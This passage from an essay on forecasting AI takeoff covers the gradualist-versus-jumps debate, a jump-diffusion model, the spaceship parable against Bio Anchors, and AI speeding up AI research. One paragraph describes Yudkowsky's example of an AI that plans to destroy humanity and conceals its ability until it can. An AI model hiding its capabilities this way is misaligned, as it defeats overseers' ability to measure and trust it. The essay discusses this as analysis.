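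Human intelligence already exists, while most start-ups promise something nobody has seen. This difference only partly answers the worry. The Sun proves that fusion works, but it doesn't show that a fusion company's first reactor will.

Yudkowsky suspected gradualists of applying their rule only where they already knew it had worked. He argued that the same reasoning would have predicted that Apple, with billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money, could find a successor 90% as good as Steve Jobs. Yudkowsky had heard second-hand that Jobs looked for such a person and found nobody. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that ordinary statistics explain this, because people who are exceptional in several ways at once are extremely rare. Christiano added that past progress in technology is a closer match for future progress in AI than differences between people are.

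### Drift, diffusion and jumps

In a comment on the discussion, David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, put the disagreement in mathematical terms. In its simplest form, his model describes progress as the sum of three parts:

X(t) = X(0) + μt + σW(t) + J(t)

X(t) is the level of ability at time t. μt is drift, or steady growth. σW(t) is diffusion, a random wandering made up of countless tiny steps. J(t) is the total of all the jumps up to time t. Any process in this broad family provably splits into these three parts. An event such as the arrival of AGI happens when X first crosses some level.

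A pure gradualist thinks a forecast could leave out the jumps without its date changing much, and a pure believer in jumps thinks the same about diffusion. Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs contains only drift and random shocks, which is one reason they could test it on 53 technologies at once. Diffusion works in much the same way everywhere and is present in every year of data, whereas jumps differ greatly between fields and most years contain none.

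We can learn much less about jumps from the data. For example, the official airspeed records from 1920 to 1959 contain no jump equal to a century of progress.

| Part of the model | Estimate from 40 years of records | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.3% a year | about 1.2 points either way |
| Size of one year's random shock | 7.3% | about 0.8 points either way |
| Yearly chance of a large jump | none seen | anything from 0 to about 7% |
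| Size of a large jump | no data | no upper limit |

The 7% comes from a standard rule. If jumps arrive at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3 / T. Forty years without a jump therefore rule out only quite high rates. In 1900, a thousand years of slow progress in explosives would have shown that large jumps came less often than about once in 330 years, but nobody could have inferred from it that the next one would be more than 2,000-fold.

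AI as a field is about seventy years old. Even if it has never had a large jump, the same rule allows a rate of up to 4% a year, or about a 35% chance of a jump in a decade. Adding data from other technologies, as AI Impacts did, helps narrow this range only if jumps arrive at similar rates in different fields. Shah assumes they do and Bensinger denies it, and more data on ships would not settle their disagreement.

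Dalrymple also suggested a middle position, in which diffusion and jumps both matter, and suspected that Yudkowsky really holds it. Someone with this view can forecast quiet years for batteries and AI just as Christiano does and still expect a jump eventually, so quiet years are only weak evidence against the view. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, finds that no new paradigm had overturned AI's trends since the debate. Five years without a jump would happen 95% of the time if the chance of a jump were 1% each year, and 59% of the time if it were 10%. Five such years are evidence against someone who expected a jump very soon, but hardly any against someone who expected one at some point this century.

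### A spaceship the size of the Moon

A trend can also be perfectly smooth and have nothing to do with the event a forecaster cares about. The blogger Scott Alexander invented a parable about this in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the Moon travels through space, so he decides that a ship will be able to do so once it is as big as the Moon. The longest ship reached 100 metres around 1843 and 200 metres with the *Great Eastern* in 1858, which suggests that length doubles every 15 years. He rounds this up to 18 because the *Great Eastern* is unusual, and takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across:

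growth needed = 350,000 / 200 = 1,750 times, or about 10.8 doublings

date = 1858 + 10.8 × 18 = about 2052

Alexander admits adjusting the numbers to get this date. The Moon is about ten times as wide as he assumed, and using its true width would make the forecast date sixty years later. Growth in ship length was also about to stall for four decades. But even accurate data would not fix the main mistake, because spaceflight depended on rockets and had nothing to do with the length of ships.

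The parable was aimed at a 2020 report in which Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was also 2052. Yudkowsky objected that brains and AIs may use computing in entirely different ways. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts.

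Cotra's defence is that computing and understanding can partly replace each other. With unlimited computing, a programmer could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. Alexander's Victorian could similarly argue that people could reach space by climbing a long enough ship stood on its end.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. Computing has proved far more relevant to AI than length was to spaceflight, since much of the improvement since 2020 came from building huge data centres. Cotra's main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by 200% a year according to the Epoch AI figures the paper uses. Combined with growth in computing itself, this made effective computing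 grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and one of Cotra's middle estimates for human-level AI was 10³³. Closing that gap takes 18 years at 3.6-fold growth a year but less than ten at 10.7-fold, which brings the date forward from 2038 to about 2030. Neither date is precise, because the true rate of algorithmic progress is still very uncertain.

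The case is partly encouraging for trend forecasting, because its measure was sensible and correcting a single rate removed much of the error. But the Victorian could not have learned from his graph that length was the wrong measure.

### Copies, trials and money

Several practical differences between AI and machines affect how much the old records apply, and they don't all point the same way.

Software costs almost nothing to copy. After *Dreadnought*, navies needed years to build fleets of similar ships, whereas a developer that finishes training an AI can put it to work immediately. *Biological Anchors* estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years, while the actual training took a few months on far larger machines. By that estimate, the machines that trained it could have run dozens of copies at the same time, and perhaps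 a thousand. Easy copying means that a jump in AI ability would affect the world sooner than a jump in ship size did, but it wouldn't make the jump in ability any larger. Rivals can also copy methods, which shortens leads. Shulman expects the most advanced developers to be months to a few years ahead of their followers.

Most software trials are quick and cheap. Brunel could build only one *Great Eastern*, and the Wright brothers practised by flying their glider like a kite, because a pilot who crashed might not get another attempt. An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model and try again the next day. This favours many small steps over rare large ones, and makes it less likely that the first working version will be highly refined, as the first atomic bomb was. The largest training runs are an exception, because they take months and cost too much for developers to repeat casually.

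One ambitious project could break the ship size record by a factor of six because anyone with enough money could order a bigger ship. Spending more can also improve AI, since larger training runs generally produce better models. When the biggest runs cost a few million dollars, a single rich company could have jumped ahead by spending a hundred times as much. That is much harder now that several companies are already spending enormous sums. Computing for the largest runs has also been growing about 3.6-fold a year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, so a run six times as large as any before it would represent only about seventeen months of growth.

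Some abilities, however, are out of reach until somebody finds the right method. Chess gives a rough measure of this. According to experiments that Christiano describes in *Biological Anchors*, modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Hardware matters more by that measure, but the old algorithms could hardly reach the standard of 2015 with any amount of computing. Yudkowsky makes the same objection about AI in general. He doubts that the methods of 2006 could match the systems of 2021 with fifty times the computing.

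Mark Xu, another participant in that debate, suggests why progress can look smooth anyway. Each algorithm benefits from more computing power only up to a point, and then the gains become small. A new algorithm mainly lets performance keep rising with computing power beyond that point. Aircraft speed behaved similarly when jets replaced propellers. If researchers usually find the next method about when the old one stops improving much, discoveries sustain the trend and don't appear as jumps. A late discovery would leave a pause and then perhaps a sudden gain, as happened with airspeed in 1956.

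AI also depends on chips, power and money, which take time to accumulate. This makes a very large jump less likely and gives outsiders some warning, because a company can't easily hide the construction of a huge data centre. It also limits how long computing for the largest runs can keep growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would increase about 366,000-fold in a decade. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would account for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 23,000 would have to come from higher spending or longer runs. Cotra projected that the largest run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. If runs stayed the same length, the largest would cost $23 trillion a decade later, about a fifth of what the world produces in a year. Growth in computing will therefore probably slow well before then, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger or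 chips much cheaper.

Finally, a capable AI might conceal its ability, and the records of ships, aircraft and weapons would not prepare a forecaster for that. Astral Codex Ten describes Yudkowsky's example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity and expects to be able to do so in a year. Until then, its best strategy is to appear less capable than it is. The measured trend would look slow and then jump, even if real ability had grown smoothly.

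### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky thinks the most important difference between AI and ships is that AI can help to design better AI. He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people. Human engineers took a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip, but it would be odd to assume that these minds would need as long. If thinking were the only thing that took time, they would need 47 seconds, though in practice they would have to wait for factories and experiments.

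Christiano agrees that the feedback could eventually become very powerful, but expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is excellent at it. He even thinks that GPT-3, with a few years of extra engineering and computers that never broke down, could have improved itself, although it might have taken billions of years. Ngo found this claim "really wild". Christiano thinks the important moment comes when AI advances its own development faster than people can, and he sees no sharp line before that.

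A simple equation separates acceleration from jumps:

yearly gain in ability = c × ability^p

Here c is a constant, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If it is higher, growth is hyperbolic, and if it is lower, the percentage growth rate falls over time. The value of p depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Whatever p is, the curve has no jumps, so feedback alone doesn't add true discontinuities. It does push towards faster growth, which may leave people little time to react.

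So far, the measured effect is modest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, while the rest takes as long as before, then:

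overall speed = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

If AI's share of the work (f) were 26%, research would go only 35% faster, even with AI doing its share instantly. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half the work. The formula is only a rough guide, because leading a project is different from doing a fixed share of the labour.

In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which is more than the formula gives for August. By November, Claude may have been leading a larger share of projects, or saving time on projects that people led. If the share followed a logistic curve through the February and August figures, it would have reached half by about the end of October, but two self-reported figures are a weak basis for any curve.

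Faster research would still need computing. If better algorithms are useless without more computing, as in the extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI researchers could work a hundred times as fast and still have to wait for the next data centre. If better algorithms let developers do much more with the chips they already have, the feedback could produce a lot of progress before chips or power stopped it. In Davidson's less extreme model, adding the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and correcting the growth rates then moved it to 2030.
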